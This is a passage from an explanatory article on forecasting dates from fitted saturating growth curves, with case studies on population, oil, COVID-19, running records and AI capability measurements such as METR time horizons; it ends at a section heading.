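Setting the ceiling 20% too low raises k by 28%, while setting it 20% too high lowers k by only 10%. More frequent readings over the same period would only narrow the uncertainty range around the wrong k, because the calculation treats the ceiling as certain.

Later readings eventually expose a badly chosen fixed ceiling, because the series rises above one that is too low and levels off below one that is too high. A forecaster who can't wait that long should repeat the fit with the lowest and highest ceilings that the outside evidence allows, and also with L free. If the free fit is much better than any of the fixed ones, either the outside value or the chosen curve is wrong.

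## Turning a fitted curve into a date

People who ask for a forecast usually want a date, but a saturating curve never reaches its asymptote. To give saturation a date, someone must choose a threshold just below the asymptote. The *threshold date* is the time when the fitted curve crosses that threshold.

A *relative threshold* is a share of the curve's own asymptote, such as 99% of L. *Analysis of a growth model inspired by Gompertz and Korf laws* (2016) sets thresholds this way for populations and tumours. A growing curve that starts below a relative threshold always reaches it, whatever the value of L. An *external level*, such as 90% of adults or a two-hour marathon, does not depend on the fit, and the curve may level off before reaching it. When that happens, Di Crescenzo and colleagues set the crossing time to infinity. This convention is useful when some plausible curves cross the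 level and others don't.

### The inverse formulas

Solving each curve's equation for the time at which it reaches a level y* gives:

- Exponential with offset: t = (1/k)·ln(A/(L − y*))
- Gompertz: t = t0 − (1/k)·ln(ln(L/y*))
- Logistic: t = t0 + (1/k)·ln(y*/(L − y*))
- Richards: t = t0 − (1/k)·ln(((L/y*)^ν − 1)/ν)

If an S-shaped curve has a lower level B, the forecaster first subtracts B from both y* and L. When y* is at or above L, every formula fails, because it divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number. Software usually returns a missing value, which is easy to drop by accident.

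For a relative threshold, L cancels out. The logistic takes (ln 81)/k, or about 4.4/k, to climb from 10% to 90% of its asymptote. Studies of how technologies spread often report this time as the length of the transition. If k is 0.4 a year, the transition takes 11 years. Getting from 90% to 99% takes another 6.0 years, and from 99% to 99.9% another 5.8. Near the top of any of the four curves, shrinking the gap tenfold takes about 2.3/k, so any cutoff for calling the series saturated is arbitrary.

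The choice of endpoint matters in Molina-Cuevas's COVID-19 forecasts for the European Union, where the fitted curves gave end dates almost three months apart. The forecasts end the outbreak one case short of the ceiling, so its length depends on its size. With the same k and t0, a logistic outbreak ten times as large lasts 2.3/k longer. If the end is set at 99% of the ceiling instead, the same fits give about 107 days for the logistic, 128 for the Richards and 133 for the three-parameter Gompertz, a spread of less than four weeks.

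A relative threshold can also be ambiguous, because its reference level can come from either the fitted curve or the smoothed data. Di Crescenzo and colleagues fitted a Richards curve to France's cumulative oil production from 1958 to find when cumulative production passed 1.5 times its level at the inflection point. Their formula uses the inflection level of the fitted curve and gives 12.3 years after 1958. Their simulations use the level from the smoothed data, where the inflection comes earlier and lower, and give an average of 9.8 years. The simulated noise explains almost none of the difference, since the fitted curve itself reaches the lower threshold after 9.9 years.

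### Dates for the readings 50, 70 and 80

The next table applies the formulas to the three curves that pass exactly through readings of 50, 70 and 80 at times 0, 1 and 2.

| Curve | Asymptote | Reaches 84 | Reaches 86 | Reaches 88 | Reaches 99% of its own asymptote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential with offset | 90.0 | 2.74 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.47 |
| Gompertz | 87.3 | 2.88 | 3.87 | never | 4.35 |
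| Logistic | 85.6 | 3.14 | never | never | 3.66 |

The curves reach 84 within half a period of one another, but only some of them ever reach 86. Their order also reverses when the threshold is a percentage of each curve's own asymptote instead of a fixed value. The logistic never reaches 86, yet it is the first to reach 99% of its asymptote, because it has the lowest asymptote and the highest rate constant. An early saturation date can therefore result from a low asymptote rather than fast growth.

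### How the date depends on the asymptote

In the logistic formula, L appears only in the term −(1/k)·ln(L − y*). Differentiating with respect to L, with k and t0 fixed, gives

dt/dL = −1/(k·(L − y*))

Raising the asymptote makes the forecast date earlier, and the effect grows without limit as the threshold approaches the asymptote. The next table uses a logistic curve with an asymptote of 90 and a growth rate k of 0.4 per year.

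| Threshold | Years after the inflection point | Delay if L is 89 | Gain if L is 91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 0.0 | 0.06 years | 0.05 years |
| 81 | 5.5 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 85 | 7.1 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 88 | 9.5 | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 89 | 11.2 | never crosses | 1.7 years |

Jin (2026) gives a more general rule in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, a study of how to date the seasons from satellite images of plants. A small error in the level shifts the date by that error divided by the slope of the curve. On a logistic curve, the date is least sensitive to such errors at 50% of the asymptote, where the slope is steepest. The same error shifts the date 2.8 times as far at 90% of the asymptote, and about 25 times as far at 99%.

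Fitting a curve with a different L also changes k and t0, which usually reduces the effect on the date. In the earlier example, a logistic with a ceiling of 100, observed from 10 to 70, reaches 85 about 2.2 years after the last reading. Lowering the ceiling to 90 with k and t0 unchanged would increase that to 5.0 years, but a curve refitted to pass through the first and last readings takes 3.6. Refitting reduces the effect much less when the target is close to the ceiling, because the curve can't exceed L for any k or t0.

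The shape of the curve affects the date too. Jin simulated series that covered the whole curve, with a reading every 12 days and noise of about 4% of the total rise, and estimated when each reached 10%, 50% and 90% of the rise. When the true curve was a logistic, logistic fits had typical errors of 3.1, 1.6 and 3.3 days. Estimating the shape as well raised the errors at 10% and 90% to 6.4 and 5.0 days and left the error at 50% unchanged. When the true curve had a ν of 2.5, logistic fits put the 10% date 15 days late on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true date only 34.5% of the time. Letting the shape vary reduced the average error to 5 days but increased the typical error from 16 days to 22. Those dates all fell within the observed period, whereas a forecaster has to extrapolate.

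### Carrying the uncertainty into the date

The quickest way to put a range on a date is again to use its standard error. For the exponential through 50, 70 and 80, with a standard error of 1 on each reading, the date at which the curve reaches 86 has a standard error of about 1.0, which gives a 95% range of 1.3 to 5.3. Neither end makes sense, because the fitted curve was still below 75 at time 1.3, and the upper end implies that the series is almost certain to reach 86 even though a ceiling of 85 fits the readings well.

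A better method uses the many sets of parameters that a bootstrap or a Bayesian fit produces:

1. Take one complete set of parameters, keeping its L and k together because the two are correlated.
2. Calculate the threshold date with the inverse formula.
3. If the set's asymptote is at or below the threshold, record the date as infinite.
4. If a refit has no finite asymptote, use the date on the straight line or exponential that it approaches.
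5. Repeat for every set and sort the dates, with the infinite ones last.

With Bayesian draws, the share of infinite dates estimates the probability that the curve never crosses the threshold, and that probability depends on the prior. The share from bootstrap draws is only a rough substitute.

The next table gives approximate results for the exponential, using the parametric bootstrap and a standard error of 1.

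| Threshold | Date on the fitted curve | Draws that never cross | Median date, all draws | Median date, crossing draws only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 2.7 | 8% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 86 | 3.3 | 20% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 88 | 4.3 | 35% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 92 | never | 62% | never | 4.4 |

The last column shows the result when the software drops the missing values without warning. The draws that reach 88 have high ceilings and also tend to climb faster after the last reading. Keeping only these draws moves the median from 4.3 to 3.5, and even their average, which a few very late dates pull up, is only about 3.9. The range also becomes too narrow. Among the crossing draws, 90% of the dates fall between 2.7 and about 6, but the range has no upper end when all the draws are included. For a threshold of 92, the crossing draws suggest a date of 4.4, even though most of the draws never reach that threshold.

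Leaving out a model that never crosses the threshold has a similar effect. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of AI task lengths, omits its one saturating model from its tables of dates. The text explains the omission, but a reader who saw only the tables would miss it.

Profile likelihood can give a range for the date directly. The forecaster fixes a trial date, refits the curve so that it passes through the threshold at that date, and keeps the date if the fit is acceptable. For the exponential and a threshold of 86, the 95% range starts at about 2.5 and has no upper limit, because the profile range for the ceiling, 82 to 111, includes values below 86. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) describes a mature literature on the similar problem of finding the dose or other input at which a fitted curve reaches a given level.

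### Reporting a median and a chance of never

The average date is meaningless if some of the dates are infinite, but the median is still meaningful as long as fewer than half of them are. For the threshold of 88, the forecaster could report an even chance of crossing by time 4.3 and a 35% chance of never crossing. Jin proposes something similar for features of a seasonal curve that may not exist, reporting a distribution of dates and the probability that the feature exists.

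If more than half the draws never cross the threshold, the median crossing time is "never", and the chance of crossing by a stated time is more useful. For a threshold of 92, that chance is about 25% by time 5. A forecast with a stated time is also easier to check than a probability of never crossing, because no finite series can show that a crossing will never happen.

These probabilities still depend on the exponential being the right curve. For a threshold of 86, the share of draws that never cross is 20% on the exponential, about 36% on the Gompertz and about 55% on the logistic. If the forecaster gives the three curves equal weight and pools their draws, the share is 37% and the median date is just under 4. The pooled figures reflect uncertainty about the curve's shape better than any one curve's do, although they leave out shapes the forecaster did not fit.

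It is safer to take a date from each model's curve and pool the dates than to average the curves and take a date from the result. In *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019), for example, the average of the climate models never reaches zero September ice this century, even with high emissions. Ice extent can't be negative, so a single model that keeps some ice would hold the average above zero even if all the others were ice-free.

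The same comparison shows how much a threshold's closeness to a floor can affect the date. In the models, ice loss slows near zero because thick ice along northern coasts is hard to melt, so researchers often define "ice-free" as less than one million square kilometres. The models' average under high emissions reaches that level in 2068. A statistical trend that curves downwards and has no floor reaches it in 2039, and reaches zero about five years later.

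### The curve's date and the first reading past it

Forecasting when the underlying level will cross a threshold is different from forecasting when a reading will first be beyond it. Noise can push a reading past the threshold early, and more readings make this more likely.

Suppose the series follows the logistic with a ceiling of 85.6, and each reading has a standard error of 1. The curve never reaches 86, but once it has flattened, each reading has about a 33% chance of being above 86. The chance that at least one of five readings will be above it is 86%. A forecast that no reading will ever exceed 86 would therefore probably be wrong, even if the forecast curve was exactly right.

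To forecast the first reading past a threshold, the forecaster adds noise to each sampled curve at the dates of future readings and records when a reading first passes the threshold. The Arctic study did this with its statistical trend, including the uncertainty in the parameters. The trend reaches zero in 2045, and the median year for the first ice-free September is 2044, with a 95% range of 2039 to 2053. The two dates are close because the trend is falling steeply at zero. They could be decades apart on a curve that flattens just short of the threshold.

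Sporting records are a series of exceptional results, so a forecast of when the next barrier will be broken needs to state the odds. *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (2019) fitted an exponential with offset to the men's world records and calculated *prediction intervals*, which are ranges for a single new result rather than for the curve. At odds of 1 in 10, the first official time under two hours would come in May 2032. The magazine Outside explains that the date on the central curve corresponds to an even chance, so it is later than the 1 in 10 date.

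The estimated limit at those odds was 1:58:05, less than two minutes below the threshold, so the date was very sensitive to new data. Open Forum's *The quest for the two hour marathon* (2022) reports that the 1-in-10 date moved nine years earlier, to April 2023, when the model's author added one record, Eliud Kipchoge's 2:01:09 from September 2022. At odds of 1 in 4, the updated model gave November 2031.

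The odds in this model are for a single run on a given day. If four races a year each offered an independent 1-in-10 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 34%. The date at which a single race reaches given odds therefore differs from the date by which the barrier has the same odds of having been broken, and a forecast should state which date it gives.

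## Forecasts of population, oil, epidemics and running records against outcomes

The oldest forecasts made with these curves date from the 1840s, so their outcomes are well known.

### Belgium: two ceilings from the same readings

In 1838, Verhulst subtracted a braking term from exponential growth to find the largest population that Belgium could reach. *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population* (Delmas, 2004) reports that he tried four versions of the term, proportional to p², p³, p⁴ and log p, where p is the population. They gave similar results, so he kept p², the simplest, which produces the logistic. The p³ version is a Richards curve with ν = 2.

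In a memoir published in 1845, he applied the logistic to Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and found a ceiling of 6.6 million. Two years later he switched to an exponential with offset, and the ceiling rose to 9.4 million:

p = 9.439 − 5.812·exp(−0.00752·t)

Here p is in millions and t is the number of years since 1815. Verhulst made the change because he had decided that the slowdown should depend on the *share* of the population above a "normal" level rather than on the number of people above it, not because of new data.

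Setting t to 0, 15 and 30 in this equation gives 3.63, 4.25 and 4.80 million. A logistic curve through the same three values has a ceiling of 6.6 million by the three-point formula, which was Verhulst's earlier answer. The two forecasts therefore differ only because they use different curves. A Gompertz curve through these values would have a ceiling of 7.4 million.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential with offset | Actual population |
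| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 6.1 million | 6.4 million | 6.7 million |
| 1947 | 6.4 million | 7.3 million | 8.5 million |
| 2026 | 6.6 million | 8.3 million | 11.9 million |

Belgium's population passed the first ceiling in the late 1890s and the second in the 1960s. The 2026 figure from Statbel, the country's statistical office, is 80% above the first ceiling and 26% above the second.

Verhulst's population figures were also unreliable. A census in 1846 counted 4.34 million people, well below the 4.80 million he had used for 1845. Replacing his last figure with the census count would have lowered the logistic ceiling to about 4.35 million, although his earlier figures may also have been too high.

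Belgium's growth later sped up, so better data would not have made the forecast accurate. The population grew by about 0.4% a year in the decade after 1846 and by about 1% a year in the 1900s. The percentage growth rate can't rise on a logistic curve or on an exponential with offset. In the address that Shulman reprints, Yule suggests that a population might move from a slower logistic cycle to a faster one when an agricultural country starts to develop industries, which fits Belgium well. More recently, the growth has come from migration. Belga News Agency's *Belgium's population tops 11.8 million, driven by migration* (2026) reports that deaths exceeded births in 2025 for the fourth year running, while arrivals exceeded departures by 47,562.

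Verhulst had made his first ceiling, for Belgium's population, conditional on the country's laws and customs not changing notably. He attached the same condition to a ceiling of 40 million for France. That ceiling looked right for a century, as France had about 40 million people in 1946, but its European territory now has about 66 million.

### The United States: right for forty years

Pearl and Reed fitted their logistic to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million and an inflection point in 1914, so the data covered slightly less than half of it. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) checked the forecast against three later censuses and refitted the curve with the new counts, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table adds later censuses, with all figures in millions.

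| Year | Forecast from data to 1910 | Forecast from data to 1940 | Census |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The original forecast, a curve with three parameters, stayed within 4% of the census for four decades but then quickly became inaccurate. The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%. The population passed the ceiling between July 1966, when it was 196.6 million, and July 1967, when it was 198.7 million, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003). The Census Bureau's estimate for July 2025 was 341.8 million, 73% above the ceiling, as reported in FOX 29's *US population growth slowest since COVID-19 pandemic*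 (2026).

The refit curve matched the 16 censuses from 1790 to 1940 more closely than the original, with a typical error of 0.9 million against 1.4 million, but its forecast for 1950 was worse. It missed that census by 5%, while the original missed by less than 2%. The 1930s had been a decade of low birth rates and little immigration, and the refit treated part of that slump as an approach to the ceiling. Pearl and colleagues had written that only the 1950 count would show whether the 1940 miss was a minor fluctuation or the start of a different trend, and they declined to say which curve would do better.

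The baby boom followed, and the population grew by 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s, compared with 7% in the 1930s. Growth in the 1950s was also faster than in the 1910s or 1920s, so by 1960 Yule's check clearly ruled out a single logistic.

Pearl and Reed always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of its growth, including economic and social ones. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test because they did not state in advance how large a change would count. A defender can therefore classify any change that ruins the forecast as serious.

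The statistician Ronald Fisher made a more practical objection in 1927, which Delmas quotes. He thought the logistic was an admirable curve for filling in short gaps, and even for short-range prediction if the forecaster had no other relevant information. But forecasters of human populations also have census records of people's ages, which show how many will soon reach childbearing age or old age. Fisher considered this age data more valuable than the population totals.

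### Ceilings that move

Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015) describes how often this kind of forecast has failed. The world's population had passed Pearl's limit of 2 billion by 1930. In 1995 the mathematician Joel Cohen reported that the dozens of estimates he had collected of the largest population the Earth could support ranged from under 1 billion to over 1 trillion. He blamed the low estimates on treating the limit as a constant, when people raise it by clearing land, building irrigation canals and inventing machines.

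Perrin Meyer and Jesse Ausubel put this criticism into the logistic in *Carrying Capacity* (1999). They kept the growth equation but let the ceiling follow an S-curve of its own:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L(t))

L(t) = L1 + L2 / (1 + exp(−c·(t − tL)))

L1 is the old ceiling and L2 is the amount that new technology adds to it. The constants c and tL set how fast the technology spreads and when it is halfway through spreading. If the population is close to L1 when the new technology arrives, growth nearly stops and then picks up again. If the technology arrives earlier, the two phases can merge into one long rise. Meyer and Ausubel applied the model to the populations of England and Japan and found that it matched the effect of industrialisation.

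This model describes well what went wrong with the fixed ceilings, but it is much less useful for forecasting. It has six parameters instead of three, and until the second rise begins, the series contains practically no information about L2 or tL. Even with this equation, a forecaster in 1910 could not have known how much the ceiling would rise or when.

Letting the ceiling rise with the population can cause the opposite error. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a model in which more people create proportionally more resources. According to Nautilus, the fitted population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, a date they chose partly as a joke. The actual population is about 8 billion. The world's percentage growth rate was rising when they fitted the model, but it peaked later in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

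An ordinary logistic can also fit growth with a moving ceiling for a while, by estimating a higher fixed ceiling. Texas A&M University's handout *U.S. Population Data* fits a year-by-year version of the logistic to the census counts from 1790 to 2000 and finds a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice Pearl and Reed's. To follow the later growth, the curve has to start at 7.8 million in 1790, twice the census count of 3.9 million. Extended to 2025, it gives about 328 million, which is 4% too low. Pearl and Reed's curve was about as accurate after 30 years, so this accuracy is weak evidence for the new ceiling.

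### Oil: a limit supplied from outside

In his 1956 paper *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert took the total amount of oil from geologists instead of estimating it from the production curve. He then drew a bell-shaped curve of yearly production with that total as the area under it. For the United States, he forecast that production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels and around 1970 if it was 200 billion.

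In Hubbert's forecast, a third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, and a logistic behaves similarly. By the end of 1955 the United States had produced roughly 52 billion barrels and was adding about 2.5 billion a year. A logistic that matches both figures peaks in about 1964 if the total is 150 billion barrels, and in about 1972 if it is 200 billion. Errors in the total therefore had a fairly small effect on the date of the peak, which helped Hubbert.

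American production peaked in 1970 at about 3.5 billion barrels a year, around 17% above Hubbert's higher curve, and stayed fairly close to that curve for the next two decades. It fell until 2008, when it averaged 5 million barrels a day. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then opened up oil in shale that had been too expensive to extract. By 2018 the country was producing more than in 1970, and in 2024 it produced about 13 million barrels a day. Total production to date is well over 200 billion barrels. Hubbert's forecast was right about the oil that the industry of his time could recover, but not about all the oil the country would ever produce.

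His world forecast was less accurate. Sandberg and colleagues report that it put the peak between 1985 and 2000. The later date corresponds to an assumed total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000, and production continued to rise. By 2016, the world had extracted 1,423 billion barrels, according to the figures from Jones and Willms cited earlier. The outside estimate of the limit was too low, and the shape of the curve could not compensate for that error.

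Adam Brandt's *Testing Hubbert* (2007) compared six simple models on production data from 139 regions, ranging from American states to continents. Hubbert's bell curve was useful in many of them but far from universal, and production usually rose faster than it later fell. A symmetric curve puts half of total production before the peak. If the decline is slower than the rise, more than half is still to come at the peak, so a symmetric fit underestimates the total.

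In *Hubbert's Legacy* (2010), Steve Sorrell and Jamie Speirs reviewed methods for estimating total recoverable oil from past production or discoveries, including Hubbert linearisation. They found that different curves and different stretches of data could give inconsistent totals for the same region. They concluded that the methods apply less widely than their supporters claim, have wider margins of error than people usually assume, and tend to underestimate the total. The Bass fits also gave totals that were too low, but in the case of oil, new technology and higher prices have also raised the true total.

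### One wave in China, many waves worldwide

In February 2020, Kimberlyn Roosa and colleagues published *Real-time forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in China from February 5th to February 24th, 2020*. They fitted a generalised logistic curve, a Richards curve and a model made up of overlapping smaller epidemics to cumulative confirmed cases, and refitted all three each day. The table shows the range of the three models' average forecasts for 24 February, based on data up to 9 February.

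| Area | Forecast total | Reported total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubei province | 37,415 to 38,028 | about 64,800 |
| Rest of mainland China | 11,588 to 13,499 | about 12,900 |

The forecast for the rest of China was right. The one for Hubei was about 40% too low, and about half of that gap appeared in a single day. On 12 February the province began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, which added more than 13,000 cases. A fitted curve could not have predicted this change. The rest of the gap is harder to dismiss, since some of those patients would have tested positive later and others had no access to a test. The three models agreed closely, but they all used the same counts, so their agreement did not protect against error.

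The forecasts did better on the main question, whether the outbreak was levelling off. Hubei's total did level off, at about 68,000. Xydas and Kostas cite the forecasts as evidence that Richards curves can predict a slowdown.

Under a strict lockdown, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so new cases shrink by roughly the same fraction every day. All four curves approach their asymptotes in this way, which is why they suit a single contained wave. The asymptote in Hubei would hold only as long as the controls did, because only about 0.1% of the province's roughly 58 million people had become confirmed cases and nearly everyone could still catch the disease.

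In *Prediction of epidemic trends in COVID-19 with logistic model and machine learning technics* (July 2020), Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a logistic model to estimate the final size of the pandemic. From data up to mid-June, they forecast that it would peak in late October with a cumulative 14.12 million infections worldwide. The reported total passed that number in July, reached about 45 million in late October and eventually exceeded 700 million.

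Daily case counts already gave reason to doubt the 14.12 million ceiling in mid-June. The total was about 8 million, more than half the ceiling, so on a logistic curve daily cases would have been falling since early June, but they were still rising. Under Tátrai and Várallyay's rule, the estimate would have wrongly counted as reliable, because the fitted ceiling was less than 1.8 times the latest total, well within the range they accepted.

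Sandberg and colleagues attribute such failures partly to poor government responses and partly to second and third waves that the models left out. Suppose a first wave infects 100 people, with k at 0.2 a day and its midpoint on day 40, and a second infects 300, with k at 0.1 a day and its midpoint on day 150. On day 70 the running total is 99.9, including 0.1 from the second wave. A logistic curve fitted to those 70 days would match the data closely and put the ceiling near 100, but the final total is 400. A range calculated from the fit would be narrow because the data determine the size of the *first* wave.

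A sum of logistic waves is not a logistic curve. Between waves, the percentage growth of the running total falls almost to zero and then rises again, which cannot happen on any of the four curves. The world total combines waves that started at different times in different countries, so new outbreaks can hide the slowdown in older ones.

Forecasters can fit each wave of an epidemic separately. Xydas and Kostas cite work in which a Richards model was able to project turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, which came in several stages. This works for a wave that has already begun, but it can't predict the date or size of the next one, which may depend on when people relax their precautions or how the virus changes.

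### Running records

In *Are there limits to running world records?* (2005), Alan Nevill and Gregory Whyte found that logistic curves fitted the speeds of twentieth-century middle- and long-distance records significantly better than straight lines did. The fitted limits were only 1% to 3% above the men's record speeds of the time. They thought the women's 1500 metres record of 3:50.46 might already be at the limit. The table compares the records when the study appeared with those at the end of 2025.

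| Event | 2005 | End of 2025 | Gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men's 800 m | 1:41.11 | 1:40.91 | 0.2% |
| Men's 1500 m | 3:26.00 | 3:26.00 | none |
| Men's 5000 m | 12:37.35 | 12:35.36 | 0.3% |
| Men's 10,000 m | 26:17.53 | 26:11.00 | 0.4% |
| Men's marathon | 2:04:55 | 2:00:35 | 3.6% |
| Women's 1500 m | 3:50.46 | 3:48.68 | 0.8% |

The forecast for men's track records has done well so far. In twenty years, the record speeds in the table have risen by less than 0.5%, well within the 1% to 3% that the curves allowed. Earlier work fitted straight lines, which have no limit and implied that women would eventually outrun men. In the 1500 metres, the women's record time is still 11% longer than the men's.

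The suggested limit of 3:50.46 for the women's 1500 metres lasted ten years, until Genzebe Dibaba ran 3:50.07 in 2015. Faith Kipyegon has since lowered the record three times. The estimate was less than 1% off, but even an error that small made it wrong as a claim that nobody would run faster.

The way records are collected may have contributed to this mistake. A record is the best result so far, so after one exceptional run the series can stay flat for years even if other runners continue to improve. When a curve is fitted to the series, that flat stretch is hard to distinguish from a limit. The record of 3:50.46, set in 1993, stood for 22 years.

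The marathon record has improved by more than the study's limit of 1% to 3% for men's records in general. Better shoes probably explain part of this. Around 2016, elite runners began racing in shoes with stiff plates and very springy foam, which reduce the energy needed to run at a given speed. These shoes can't explain Dibaba's record, which was set earlier.

### Three causes of failure

These forecasts failed for three different reasons, and more data would have cured only one of them outright.

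When the data cover too little of the curve, very different ceilings fit them. Verhulst's ceilings of 6.6 and 9.4 million are the clearest example. Later data narrow the range, provided the series stays on the same curve.

If the forecaster has chosen the wrong curve, the forecast range can be narrow and still exclude the actual outcome. Brandt's lopsided production histories show how this happens in oil. More data help only if the forecaster also tries other curve shapes.

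If *the limit has changed*, the curve and its ceiling may have been right when the forecaster fitted them. Shale oil and the second waves of COVID-19 are examples. A forecaster can't foresee such a change from the earlier data, only from knowledge of the subject. For a growing total, the clearest sign afterwards is a sustained rise in the percentage growth rate, as in the United States after 1940.

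The causes can overlap, and a changed limit is the most convenient one to blame, because a forecaster who estimated the ceiling badly can nearly always point to some new technology or policy. This explanation is more convincing if the forecast was accurate for a long time before the change, as Pearl and Reed's was, and if the date of the change matches the break in the series. The world oil forecast fails this test because production was already far above Hubbert's curve by the time of the supposed peak.

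These cases also don't show how often saturating forecasts fail, because famous failures are not a random sample. People cite a forecast of 14 million infections because it was so wrong, and forget accurate forecasts of household telephone ownership. People can also remember successes selectively. Hubbert's date of 1970 is much better known than his date of 1965, although both were in the same paper. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comprehensive set of COVID-19 forecasts, and that not all the failed peak-oil predictions they plot came from fitting S-curves. Estimating a failure rate requires series chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out, such as the 25 telephone series that Meade and Islam used for their hold-out tests.

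## Saturating curves fitted to AI progress

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right, so scores have a known ceiling of 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have no built-in limit, so anyone who fits a logistic curve to them has to estimate the ceiling from the data.

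### Benchmark scores

A benchmark's real ceiling may be lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that always gives the right answer will score about 95%. The ceiling matters most when forecasting the dates of scores close to it. On a logistic with a ceiling of 100% and growth rate k, climbing from 90% to 94% takes 0.55/k. With a ceiling of 95% and the same k, it takes 1.65/k, three times as long, and the curve never reaches 96%.

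Ability may still be rising when test scores level off. Suppose ability grows at a steady pace, and the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The average score then follows an S-curve that flattens once even the hardest questions are easy, so its asymptote depends on the test and not on any limit to the technology.

Several benchmarks have already reached this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which leave almost no room for a stronger model to improve. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores on that benchmark can still rise.

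A logistic curve with a known ceiling can therefore help estimate when a test will stop being useful, but not what happens to ability afterwards. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* similarly argues that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of much later models, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge those models.

### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to put weak and strong models on one scale. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

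p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This curve is also logistic, in the logarithm of t, but t is task length instead of calendar time, and the curve is not evidence about whether progress will level off.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

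METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It considers a logistic a poor fit because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce very different asymptotes. METR tried a sigmoid in its original paper, and the fitted inflection point was far in the future.

### A logistic fitted to minutes

Ge, Bastani and Bastani reached the opposite result in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They used least squares to fit a three-parameter logistic to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the preprint appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors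 of about 5 and 18 minutes.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the plateau can be estimated from the date of that point. *tdko's Shortform* reports that METR measured time horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating linearly between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. With a k of 2.9 a year, this curve has a mean squared error of about 27 on METR's published horizons, which matches the paper.

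The next table compares that curve with four of the measurements.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Logistic fitted to minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 82 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 128 minutes |

The curve is wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 for GPT-2 and about 17 for GPT-4, but both errors are small in minutes. The 7% error for GPT-5 adds more to the sum of squares than those two errors combined. As described earlier for noise models, the largest readings dominate a least-squares fit on the original scale. Only three of the 15 models came out after the fitted inflection point, and the evidence for a slowdown comes largely from them.

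METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the same 15 horizons curve upwards because growth was faster after early 2024 than before. A logistic can only curve downwards on a log scale, so the fit keeps improving as its asymptote increases towards infinity. Yule's check leads to the same conclusion.

The comparison of 27 with 340 also exaggerates the logistic's advantage. METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm, so it was bound to do worse when scored in minutes. An exponential fitted to the same horizons in minutes has a mean squared error of about 90. The logistic still does better on this scale, but it has an extra parameter, and its advantage depends on errors being about the same size in minutes for every model. That assumption is hard to believe for horizons that run from two seconds to nearly three hours. It also makes the ceiling look far more certain than it is,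 since the 95% profile range would exclude a plateau of five hours.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the curves minimise different errors. They describe their work as a competing hypothesis rather than a rigorous forecast, and call continued exponential growth plausible. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they argue that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons".

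### Two technologies multiplied together

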